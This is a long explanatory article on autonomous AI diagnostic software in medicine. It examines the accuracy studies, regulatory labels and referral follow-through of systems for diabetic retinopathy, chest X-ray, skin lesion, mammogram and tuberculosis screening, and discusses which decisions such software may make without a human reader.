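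Age often made a bigger difference than ethnicity. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 or older. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged about 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or older. Human graders were also less accurate with older patients. In two London programmes, the first grader correctly referred 99.4% of cases of active proliferative disease in patients under 30 but 91.7% in those aged 75 or older.

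#### Seven algorithms at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own screening programme with human graders. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2020) tested seven algorithms on stored pictures of 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The VA refers anyone with retinopathy, however mild, and anyone with an ungradable picture. The study therefore counted both as positive, for the software and for the graders.

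Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the original VA grades. These figures can't be compared with those from a pivotal trial, because a single tiny bleed is enough for a diagnosis of mild retinopathy.

Three experts then regraded 735 visits, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. By this stricter standard, the VA's own graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Only one algorithm matched them on both measures. Two others had a higher sensitivity, 93%, but raised more false alarms. In the worst result, one algorithm missed 11 of 43 cases of proliferative retinopathy in readable pictures, while the VA graders missed none. All seven algorithms either had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use, so a clinic could have bought that one.

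The comparison between the two cities shows why it matters how ungradable images are counted. In Atlanta, where every patient's pupils were dilated, 2.5% of visits were ungradable, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, which did not routinely use dilating drops. The algorithms had higher positive predictive values in Seattle (42% to 63%) than in Atlanta (25% to 39%), which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to a higher rate of retinopathy in Seattle. But the rates they compare, 30% and 15%, include ungradable visits. Retinopathy was about equally common in the two cities, at 13.7% in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. The algorithms probably looked more precise in Seattle mainly because more of its images were ungradable, and flagging those images counted as correct.

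#### The companies that stayed out

The VA researchers invited 23 companies to take part in their comparison. Five agreed, on condition that the paper would not match results to companies, so a buyer cannot tell which algorithm missed the proliferative cases. The London study invited 25 companies and named the eight that accepted. Both studies invited the makers of IDx-DR and ARDA, but neither company took part, so a clinic that wants to compare either system with its rivals will probably have to run its own test.

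### What a local test can establish

A few months of silent running will give a good estimate of how many patients the software rejects, how many it flags and how many of those flagged need a specialist, which is enough to plan appointments. It can also reveal a gross mismatch, such as a threshold set for a different referral policy or a camera that works poorly with the software.

Sensitivity takes much longer to measure, because only patients with the disease count toward it. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients with readable pictures, 50 of whom have referable disease, and the software finds 44 of them. The estimate is 88%, but the true figure could be from about 76% to 95%. Specificity, measured on the other 950, would be accurate to within about two points. Measuring sensitivity to within five points would take about 175 people with the disease. At the same rate of disease, that means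 screening 3,500 patients, which would take seven years at a practice that screens 500 people a year.

Several small clinics can pool their results if they use the same camera and protocol. A clinic can also add stored pictures of patients with known disease, which gives a better estimate of sensitivity if those cases are as mild as the ones it usually sees. It should calculate predictive values only from patients who came for routine screening.

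Someone must also grade the patients the software cleared, to find the cases it missed. Leaving even a few ungraded can change the result. At Lodi, 15 cleared patients had no complete report from an ophthalmologist. If three of them had referable disease, the software's sensitivity would fall from 100% to 89%. If grading everyone costs too much, readers can grade all the flagged patients and a random third of the cleared ones, counting each miss as three. This estimate will be less precise, since one extra miss changes it a good deal.

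The clinic should write down its pass mark before it looks at the results and apply it to the lower end of the interval. It should also decide in advance how to count refusals and how many it will accept.

One clinic's test cannot show that a system is equally accurate for every group of patients. The London researchers needed about 200,000 visits to compare how well proliferative disease was detected across three ethnic groups. A clinic that finds no misses among its four Black patients with severe disease has learned almost nothing about the system's accuracy for that group, and should look for a larger study that included similar patients. The test also covers only one version of the software and one set of cameras and staff, so the clinic has to keep checking accuracy after launch.

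Like IDx-DR's pivotal trial, a silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on a result, such as whether doctors stop looking for eye disease in patients the software has cleared. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, reports the same gap in most research on these systems, which measures accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

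## Which decisions the system may make alone

Once a clinic knows how often a screening system is wrong, it has to decide which results can take effect before a person checks them. The system either flags a patient or clears them, and the clinic can set a different rule for each result. It can let the software refer patients while a person reads the images the software would clear. It can let the software clear patients while a person reads the images the software flags. Or it can let the software do both, as the US retinopathy systems do.

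In the IDx-DR trial, the software was wrong much more often when it flagged people than when it cleared them, so it matters which of these decisions it may make alone. Of the 819 people with a result, it flagged 238, 65 of them wrongly, and cleared 581, 25 of them wrongly.

| Software may act alone to | Patients whose images a person reads | Errors the reader could catch | Errors that take effect unread |
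|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 581 | 25 missed cases | 65 false alarms |
| Clear | 238 | 65 false alarms | 25 missed cases |
| Refer and clear | 0 | None | 65 false alarms and 25 missed cases |

Retinal programmes have tried both partial arrangements. In the Thai national study, the software could refer patients alone, but specialists reviewed every image. At Stanford, specialists read only the images that the software had flagged or could not grade. Zhang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2% for the Stanford combination. Specialists in this arrangement can correct the software's false alarms but not its missed cases, because they don't see the images it has cleared.

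### The argument from referral

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a false alarm will not expose anyone to unnecessary treatment, because an eye specialist examines every referred patient first. This argument is sound for referrals, since nobody gets laser treatment based on the software's result alone. A false alarm mainly takes up the patient's time and makes someone else wait longer.

The argument does not cover rule-outs, where the software clears a patient and nobody supervises the decision. In the trial, one in 23 of the people it cleared had more-than-mild retinopathy, and in a working clinic nobody would have looked at their pictures again. No treatment follows from the software's result, but these patients are harmed by going untreated.

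A strict referral-only rule would fix this, but someone would have had to read 71% of the images in the IDx-DR trial, and the share would be higher in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Patients would also go back to waiting days for a negative result. A clinic with no readers has to either let the software clear patients or not use it.

Letting the system decide alone is defensible for retinopathy because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patients the system missed in the trial mostly had the mildest referable grade, and a repeat test is due in 12 months. Many of the patients would otherwise have had no examination. But these conditions do not hold for everyone with diabetes, and the limits in the US authorisation mostly exclude people for whom the conditions do not hold.

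### The US authorisation, clause by clause

The FDA authorised IDx-DR "for use by health care providers". A family doctor can use it, because the provider need not be an eye specialist. The authorisation does not cover people who photograph their own eyes at home, with no clinic to book the referral.

IDx-DR may "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy". The word "automatically" allows it to act autonomously, while "more than mild" limits what it can report. Someone with mild retinopathy gets the same negative result as someone with none, which does little harm because US guidance at the time recommended yearly follow-up for both. A positive result is a bigger problem because it covers both moderate disease, which needs closer follow-up under the same guidance, and worse disease or swelling of the macula, which need immediate evaluation. The clinic therefore has to treat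 every positive as possibly urgent or ask someone to grade the pictures. EyeArt partly avoids this problem by reporting vision-threatening disease separately.

Patients must be at least 22, which excludes children and teenagers with type 1 diabetes. The FDA classes device patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday, and the trial's youngest participant was 22. Younger eyes may also produce more false positives. Abràmoff and colleagues found higher specificity in people over 65, and suggest that a shiny membrane on younger retinas can look like the fatty deposits that accompany macular swelling.

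Patients must also have a diabetes diagnosis. This excludes people who only have risk factors, among whom retinopathy would be much rarer. If 1% of them had more-than-mild retinopathy, only about one in 12 people flagged would have it, at the accuracy measured in the trial.

The last clause limits use to people "who have not been previously diagnosed with DR" (diabetic retinopathy), which excludes everyone whose known disease needs monitoring. These patients are more likely to have severe disease, so a false negative would be more likely and more harmful. Their doctors also need to know whether the eye has changed since last year, which a yes-or-no result cannot show. EyeArt's authorisation also covers patients already diagnosed with mild disease.

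The label excludes patients with symptoms for the same reason. New floaters can signal a torn retina, which the software does not look for, and a negative result might persuade someone to delay care. The label restricts the camera for a different reason. The trial measured accuracy on only one camera model, so the figures may not apply to others.

### One disease or several

A full eye examination can turn up diseases other than the one the patient came about. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre noted that 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a hollow in the optic disc that can be a sign of glaucoma. The software flagged five of them for retinopathy and cleared the other six. Another 26 had drusen (yellow deposits under the retina) or changes in the pigment layer, which can be early signs of age-related macular degeneration. The software flagged 13 of these participants and cleared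 the rest. The flagged patients would have reached a specialist only by luck, since the software was designed to detect retinopathy, not these other conditions.

Up to 19 of the 581 people with a negative result therefore had some other abnormality that a specialist might have wanted to see. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six people with enlarged cups had glaucoma, and that some of the 13 would have benefited from preventive supplements. They defend screening for a single disease by arguing that strong evidence supports the benefit of early detection for retinopathy, but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration.

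The software does not check the optic disc for signs of glaucoma, and how much this harms a patient depends on what the test replaces. A man who has not seen an eye doctor for three years is no worse off. But a woman who stops having full yearly examinations because she thinks the test replaces them loses her regular check for glaucoma. Staff should tell her that the test found no diabetic retinopathy needing referral, not that her eyes are healthy.

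Each disease added to the software's screening also adds false alarms. If a system tests for three diseases, clears 90% of healthy people on each and makes unrelated errors, only 73% of healthy people pass all three tests. Adding diseases may be worthwhile where specialists have spare appointments and early treatment works. EyeArt's European approval covers two more eye diseases, so a clinic in Europe has to decide which results it will act on.

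### Who sees the people the software clears

In other fields, makers have mostly sought authority for their systems to clear patients. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays as normal. DERM, from Skin Analytics in London, lets hospitals discharge patients with harmless skin lesions, and Vara, from a Berlin company of the same name, reports some mammograms as normal. Tuberculosis programmes use similar software to decide who needs a laboratory test.

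| Task | What the software may do alone | Who sees a person it clears | Next planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy screening (US) | Refer or clear | A doctor who cannot read the image | 12 months |
| Chest X-ray (ChestLink) | Report as normal | The doctor who ordered the X-ray | None |
| Skin lesion (DERM) | Clear for discharge | No dermatologist | None |
| Screening mammogram (Vara) | Report as normal | Nobody | Next screening round, often two years |
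| Tuberculosis triage | Send for a laboratory test or clear | A health worker at the site | Usually none |

#### Chest X-rays

ChestLink reports an X-ray as normal only when it is highly confident, and radiologists read the rest. The Radiological Society of North America describes a Danish study in which ChestLink recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have removed 7.8% of all the X-rays from the radiologists' queue. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the number of abnormal X-rays as 1,100, so the software must also have cleared about ten of those. About one in 13 of the X-rays it called normal was therefore abnormal. The proportion was this high despite the software's very high sensitivity because patients with abnormal X-rays greatly outnumbered the others.

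The results look better in primary care. Oxipit reports a Finnish study of 9,579 stored X-rays, about half of them normal, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. At those rates, it would have cleared about 1,700 X-rays, of which about ten, or one in 170, were abnormal.

How serious an error is depends on what counts as normal. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) tested a different program on X-rays ordered by family doctors. The program classified 20% of them as normal and was wrong about 36 of those, roughly one in 26, but the radiologists who audited the errors considered none clinically significant. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that there is no agreed definition of normal. Some studies exclude X-rays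 that show an old scar or harmless variation, while others accept them. Under a looser definition, the software can clear more X-rays and fewer of its results count as errors.

The patient's own doctor offers some protection. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A doctor who knows about those symptoms can order one. But if someone has a vague cough, a missed tumour could remain undetected for months because no one schedules another X-ray.

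Oxipit's system has a European CE mark for autonomous reporting, and Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted it. UK hospitals cannot use it this way. According to Nash and colleagues, UK radiation rules still require a human to sign off every report, and in a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

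*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that other programs cleared a larger share of X-rays, 42.3% on average, with a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. At that sensitivity, more than twice as many abnormal X-rays go unread as at ChestLink's 99%.

#### Skin lesions

DERM assesses patients whom a family doctor has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. If DERM labels the lesion pre-cancerous or cancerous, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels it benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

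*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts already use DERM and that all 18 trusts in the South East region are starting this autumn, extending coverage to another nine million people. Skin Analytics says that DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. At that last rate, one in every 200 patients it clears has skin cancer.

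The intended use is narrow. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) lists exclusions including patients under 18, open ulcers, and lesions that are too large for the lens, under nails, on palms or soles, or hidden by hair or tattoos. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, puts the share of ineligible lesions at about 25% in its *Committee discussion*. Excluded patients go to a dermatologist.

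Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, studied DERM at two NHS hospitals in 2021 and 2022. A dermatologist checked every patient whom the software would have discharged. These dermatologists found 12 cancers among 1,561 patients (one in 130) with the first version of the software, and none among 1,783 with the second. The researchers conclude that hospitals could drop the check for low-risk lesions.

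Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, dispute this. They note that DERM did not assess about a quarter of the cases and that the paper does not break down the reasons. The share of patients with a recorded skin cancer also fell by about half at one hospital and nearly 40% at the other between DERM's first and second versions, although new software cannot change how many patients have cancer. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, which would mean that the zero partly reflects missing data.

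The second version also labelled as benign 123 lesions whose final diagnosis was pre-cancerous or atypical, about one in 14 of its benign results. None was cancer. As with "normal" X-rays, the number of misses depends on where the hospital draws the line.

An independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), examined the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in north-west England, where a dermatologist reviewed every proposed discharge. Reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which the software had suggested a diagnosis. Of these, four that it had called benign were cancers, one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. That is one in 78, but four cases are too few to rule out the company's figure of one in 200. The true rate could also be higher than one in 78, because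 the 231 lesions that the reviewers discharged never had a biopsy.

DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous patch of sun damage. All three patients saw a dermatologist because this trust sends patients with that label to a clinic. A trust that treated the label as low priority might have left the melanoma for months, so a trust's referral rule matters as much as the software's label.

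DERM's misses do not by themselves show that dermatologists are safer. Among the lesions that went to biopsy, Earnshaw and colleagues found a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM and 88.5% for the dermatologists' first diagnosis. This comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because they had been suspicious enough to order the biopsies. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but the studies it relied on were not designed to show that the two are equivalent. Its external reviewers estimated that adding a human check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, so the check would find roughly two more cancers per 1,000 patients.

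A health service has to weigh those two cancers against the people still waiting. NHS England reports that in 2023–24 about 120,000 people on the urgent skin pathway did not get an answer within the 28-day standard, and some of them had cancer too. Dermatologists who spend less time on harmless moles can see those patients sooner. NICE's committee first wanted more research, then recommended DERM conditionally for three years while the NHS collects evidence.

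A missed basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly and rarely spreads, but a missed melanoma can kill. In either case, the patient has no scheduled repeat test and must notice a change and go back to the doctor. A mistaken rule-out by DERM is therefore harder to reverse than one by a retinopathy system, even if both miss the same share of cases.

#### Mammograms

Two radiologists read each mammogram in most European screening programmes, and about 97% of the images are normal, according to the software company Vara. In September 2026 Vara received the first CE mark for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the mark covers only organised screening. It excludes a woman with a lump, much as the retinopathy labels exclude a patient with floaters.

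The main published evidence for Vara comes from a study in which radiologists still read the images and chose when to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The result shows that the software can help radiologists find cancer, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they no longer read the images.

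*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, examined what would have happened if nobody had read the 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk scores. Those mammograms included 107 of the 5,977 cancers (1.8%) that radiologists had found at screening. They also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one. The radiologists had already missed those 625, so leaving the mammograms unread would have added only the 107 to the missed cancers.

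That is about one extra miss for every 6,700 unread mammograms, a very low rate. But the study set its 70% cut-off using the same images it was tested on, while a live programme has to fix the cut-off beforehand, and scores may shift with new machines or younger women. Each extra miss is also serious, because a breast cancer can grow and spread in the two years before the next screening invitation.

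European programmes can now adopt this arrangement if national guidelines allow it, though Vara does not expect them to switch immediately. Its certificate relies on a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading when cancer detection or recall rates fall outside set limits.

#### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis triage is the use most similar to retinopathy screening, because the software acts alone on both positive and negative results. It scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, mainly because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists.

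The WHO's minimum targets for a triage test are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 50 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis, a program that just meets these targets sends 330 for a laboratory test, 45 of whom are ill, and clears 670, five of whom are ill. The false alarms are easy to correct, since a sputum test takes hours and needs no specialist. The five missed cases harm other people as well as the patients, because untreated tuberculosis spreads through households. A health worker who hears that someone has coughed for a month should therefore be free to order the test whatever the system's score.

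### Setting the limits

A clinic can decide what a system may do alone by tracing what would happen to one wrongly flagged patient and one wrongly cleared patient. For each, staff should write down who would notice the mistake and on what date. If they can't give a date for the wrongly cleared patient, the clinic should assume that the error will last until symptoms appear.

The next step is to calculate how many patients the system clears for each case it misses, because a second reader would have to check roughly that many images to find one missed case. At a 5% disease rate, IDx-DR's trial accuracy implies about 135. The figure was 78 in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues and 6,700 in the Norwegian study. Misses that a human reader would also have made should not count against the software. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, which simulates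 different cut-offs on 114,229 mammograms, therefore separates the cancers that radiologists found from those they missed.

The number means little until the clinic considers the harm from each miss. Checking 78 lesions to find one cancer looks worthwhile when the patient has no repeat test coming, so the evidence from north-west England supports keeping the dermatologist for now. Checking 135 retinal images to find one case is harder to justify for every patient, because the case is probably mild and the next yearly test has a good chance of catching it. It becomes easier to justify if half the patients never come back for that test. The mammography figure supports letting the software clear images, but each miss does enough harm that programmes should wait for a prospective trial first.

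The software should be judged against the care patients would otherwise get. In a town with no eye doctor, that may be no examination. In a hospital where a specialist already reads every image within two days, the software has to match the specialist.

The clinic needs to consider what a false alarm would lead to before a person reviews the result. If the next step is an appointment or a sputum test, the software can usually order it alone. If the next step is a biopsy, an injection or a drug with serious side effects, a clinician should check the result first.

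If letting the system clear patients alone looks too risky, the clinic can first narrow the group by excluding people with symptoms, known disease or a history of missed appointments. It can also begin with a human check on everyone. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes testing on stored images, then supervised use, then autonomous reporting, and NHS England suggests that hospitals new to DERM start with a second reader. Hospitals should decide in advance what would justify removing that reader. If a reader checks 600 cleared patients and finds no misses, the true miss rate is probably below one in 200, provided that the reader would have recognised any misses.

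A system's authority can also differ between patients at the same clinic. NICE requires a professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin, although Skin Analytics says DERM's approval covers every skin type. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 94 lesions from people with the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and only two were cancers, one of them at its earliest stage. DERM referred both, but two cancers are far too few to show that it can safely discharge such patients alone.

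## Making sure referred patients are seen

A correct positive result doesn't protect a patient's sight by itself, however much authority a clinic gives the screening system. Retinopathy that threatens vision may need laser treatment, eye injections or surgery, which an eye specialist has to choose and carry out. If a flagged patient never sees a specialist, the disease progresses just as it would have without the test. Even one specialist visit may not be enough. *Associations Between Laser Treatment Utilization, Regional Access, and Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Woodward, Mwanansao and colleagues, 2025) reports that eye doctors at Bugando Medical Centre in northwest Tanzania had to refer patients again for laser treatment after diagnosing vision-threatening disease.

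In some programmes where human readers grade the photographs remotely, only 5% to 30% of patients with referable disease go on to see a specialist, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. That paper reports ACCESS, a randomised trial of whether an autonomous system improves that rate.

### The ACCESS trial

ACCESS enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes at two Johns Hopkins clinics in Baltimore. None had known retinopathy, and none had had an eye examination in the previous six months. The researchers randomly assigned 81 to an IDx-DR test during the clinic visit. The other 83 got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted talk and a handout on how to arrange the examination.

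All 81 people in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second group within six months. (The analysis left out one person who had joined another eye study.) The gap is large and the trial was randomised, so the result is convincing. But the design partly explains the gap, because the first group could finish the examination before going home, while the second had to make a separate trip.

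The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye specialist or optometrist within six months. The paper compares this with the 22% in the referral group and concludes that the software improved follow-through. But the 25 had just heard that they had eye disease, while the 82 in the referral group had heard only that they were due for a check. People with a positive result have a stronger reason to go, whether the result came from software or a clinician. The 64% is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 43% to 81%.

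Similar numbers of people visited an eye professional, 16 in the software group and 18 in the referral group, but they were different kinds of patient. None of the 18 had retinopathy. In the software group, the published specificity implies that a retina specialist who reread the pictures agreed with ten of the 25 positive results and judged the other 15 to be false positives. If disease was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the referral group also had it, and no examination had found it six months later. The paper does not report how many of the ten in the software group were among the 16 who attended.

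### Hearing the result at once

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they learn their result immediately. Software screened 823 adults at four clinics in 2021 and flagged 275. The researchers randomly assigned 136 to get their result immediately, with a colour-coded report. The other 139 got theirs three to five days later, by text and phone, after a person had graded the pictures.

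Within 30 days of hearing their result, 70 of the 136 people who got it immediately (51.5%) had attended, compared with 55 of the 139 in the other group (39.6%). The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so they are much more comparable than the groups in ACCESS. The difference of 12 percentage points is barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 points.

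Rural patients were more likely to attend than urban patients, and men had about twice the odds of attending that women did. A clinic that followed up only with patients from distant villages would have missed many of those who did not attend.

A larger trial in Tanzania, described on the International Centre for Eye Health's page *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, found a bigger effect. It included 2,378 people attending screening at 24 hospitals. Of those with referable disease, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks of software-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. The software-supported group also attended sooner, after an average of 10.9 days instead of 36.9.

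These percentages are lower than Rwanda's partly because they have a different denominator. The trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023), specifies that the denominator includes everyone whom UK-certified graders judged to have referable disease, even if the screening missed them. The eight weeks also started on the day of screening, but patients in the standard group usually waited two to four weeks for grading. They therefore had less time to attend after hearing their results, and some may have come after the cut-off. Both groups received the same counselling, but one received it face to face and the other by phone.

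### The software or the visit

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies, including ACCESS and RAIDERS but not the later Tanzanian trial. Patients in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend after referral (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03), and attendance was 23.9 percentage points higher.

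| Study | What the comparison group had | Attendance with AI | Attendance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (ACCESS) | Routine referral of everyone | 64% | 22% |
| US, primary care | Routine referral of everyone, in earlier years | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US, Stanford | Remote human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| China | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | Result after three to five days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
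| Thailand | Human grading led by nurses | 89.1% | 70.9% |

*In Rwanda, the software screened both groups.*

All six studies found a gain, but its size varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any one clinic. Leigh and colleagues judge the two randomised trials to have a low risk of bias and three of the other four studies to have a serious risk. They rate the evidence as low-certainty overall. They also give two inconsistent figures for attendance without AI in Thailand, 70.9% and 77.3%, and describe the gain as statistically insignificant when they use the higher one.

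Their summary for clinicians also needs a correction. It gives the gain as one extra completed referral for about every four patients screened, but the studies measured attendance among people who had been referred, so the figure should be about one for every four referred. A clinic that refers a third of its patients would have to screen about a dozen for each extra completed referral.

Most of the programmes changed other things besides the grading. The US primary care study added a phone call within two weeks to arrange the appointment. The Thai programme sent text reminders, and the Chinese one gave patients a report with treatment advice. Any of these changes could raise attendance without an autonomous system.

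There is also direct evidence that the gain does not depend on AI. *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral* (Joseph, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 801 patients in India. Some doctors' offices photographed patients' eyes for remote reading and referred those who needed it, while others referred every eligible patient with diabetes. A larger share of the photographed group attended the hospital and had confirmed retinopathy. Patients seem to respond when told that their own eyes need attention.

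The redesigned visit is therefore the better explanation for most of the gain. The software makes that visit possible where no trained reader is available. Leigh and colleagues note that a human grader could also give an immediate result, on site or over a live link, but the programmes they reviewed did not usually do this. A clinic that buys the software but sends patients their results a week later should expect a gain of much less than 24 points.

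### Following 100 people with disease

A clinic can estimate how many people with disease will reach a specialist by multiplying three rates:

People reaching a specialist = 100 × share given a result × sensitivity × referral completion

For the Johns Hopkins clinics, an earlier study of young people found that 97.5% got a result and that sensitivity was 85.7%. In ACCESS, 64% of referred patients completed their referral. At these rates, of 100 people with disease, about 98 would get a result, the software would flag 84, and 53 would see a specialist.

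Whitestone, Nkurikiye and colleagues (2024) measured a sensitivity of 92% in Rwanda (*Feasibility and acceptance of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in Rwanda*). The attendance trial excluded ungradable images, so the calculation below assumes that everyone there gets a result. The German hospital in Karlsburg did not report attendance, so its row uses the 64% attendance rate from ACCESS.

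| Programme | Get a result | Flagged | See a specialist | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, young people | 98 | 84 | 53 | 30 do not attend |
| Rwanda, immediate result | 100 (assumed) | 92 | 47 | 45 do not attend |
| Rwanda, delayed result | 100 (assumed) | 92 | 36 | 56 do not attend |
| Karlsburg, refused patients sent home | 58 | 53 | 34 | 42 get no result |

Missed appointments account for the largest loss of patients in the first three rows. At Johns Hopkins, software with perfect sensitivity would bring nine more people with disease to a specialist, while raising attendance from 64% to 80% with the current software would bring 13 more. At Karlsburg, the photographs are a bigger problem than missed appointments, and referring everyone without a result would raise the number seen from 34 to 60.

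These estimates are rough because they assume that people with disease are as easy to photograph as everyone else, except at Karlsburg, where the figures come from people with disease. They also assume that correctly flagged patients attend as often as those with false alarms. The Tanzanian trial avoided these assumptions by counting people with disease directly, and only 36 in 100 of them reached the clinic within eight weeks.

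These numbers are better than what happened before, though they look poor on their own. In the ACCESS referral group, 22 in 100 people had an examination. If people with disease attended at the same rate as the rest, about 22 in 100 of them would have had one. By that measure, the software more than doubled the number seen, but nearly half still did not see a specialist.

### What referrals cost

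False alarms take up appointments that people with disease need. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a system on 193 patients in Australia. The system flagged 17 patients, including the only two with severe disease, but the other 15 did not need referral. Such a low yield is typical of clinics where the disease is rare.

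Human readers can also refer too many people. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, Spanish family doctors who read the photographs themselves referred 34.5% of 301 patients. Only 9.6% had a recorded diagnosis of retinopathy, although the doctors referred some patients for other reasons. Referring everyone requires the most appointments. In ACCESS, the comparison group, where everyone was referred, needed 82 appointments, compared with 25 in the group the software screened first.

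Ophthalmologists are scarcest where most people with diabetes live. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a worldwide total of 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people in low-income countries and 76.2 per million in high-income countries.

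If 5% of a population of one million have diabetes, all of them are screened every year, and a third need a referral (roughly the share flagged in Rwanda), there would be nearly 17,000 referrals a year. With 3.7 ophthalmologists, each would have to see about 18 of these patients every working day, in addition to patients with cataracts, injuries and other conditions. With 76, each would see fewer than one a day. Where there are only 3.7, screening everyone with diabetes would mostly lengthen the queue unless nurses or optometrists examined many of the referred patients first.

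Families of young people with diabetes commonly cite transport, the time needed for another appointment, and confusion about whether the examination is necessary as barriers. In ACCESS, those who did not attend after a positive result were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The group was too small to rule out chance, but the pattern is consistent with cost and travel keeping people away. If so, a clinic could screen all its patients equally and Black patients and those with Medicaid could still be less likely to get follow-up care.

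### Too much reassurance

A patient whose disease the software misses leaves with a reason not to see a specialist. In the Johns Hopkins calculation, the software misses 14 of every 100 people with disease. ACCESS staff told patients with a negative result that their eye examination was normal, which is easy to understand but covers more than the software had tested.

Some patients with positive results seem to have been reassured too. After the test, 66 of the 80 people in the software group who answered a survey agreed that their eyes were healthy, but the software had cleared only 56, so at least ten agreed despite having just received a positive result. Some were probably right, given the 15 false alarms, but they had no way of knowing. Staff can check understanding by asking patients to explain what the result means and what happens next.

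A clinic could score 100% on a measure of completed eye examinations while a third of its flagged patients never saw a specialist. ACCESS counted the examination as complete once the software gave a disease result, and US quality measures give clinics credit for completed examinations. Clinics should report referral completion beside the screening rate, measured over the same follow-up period each time. In the US primary care study, attendance was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after a year, so a clinic could make its figure look much better by waiting longer to measure it.

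### Before switching on

Staff should be able to book the specialist appointment before the patient leaves. They can then discuss the date, cost and journey with the patient and settle any objections in person. Leigh and colleagues list help with scheduling among the essential parts of a programme, along with immediate results, counselling and a personal report. None of their six studies tested booking by itself, so nobody knows how much it adds, but it takes only a few minutes.

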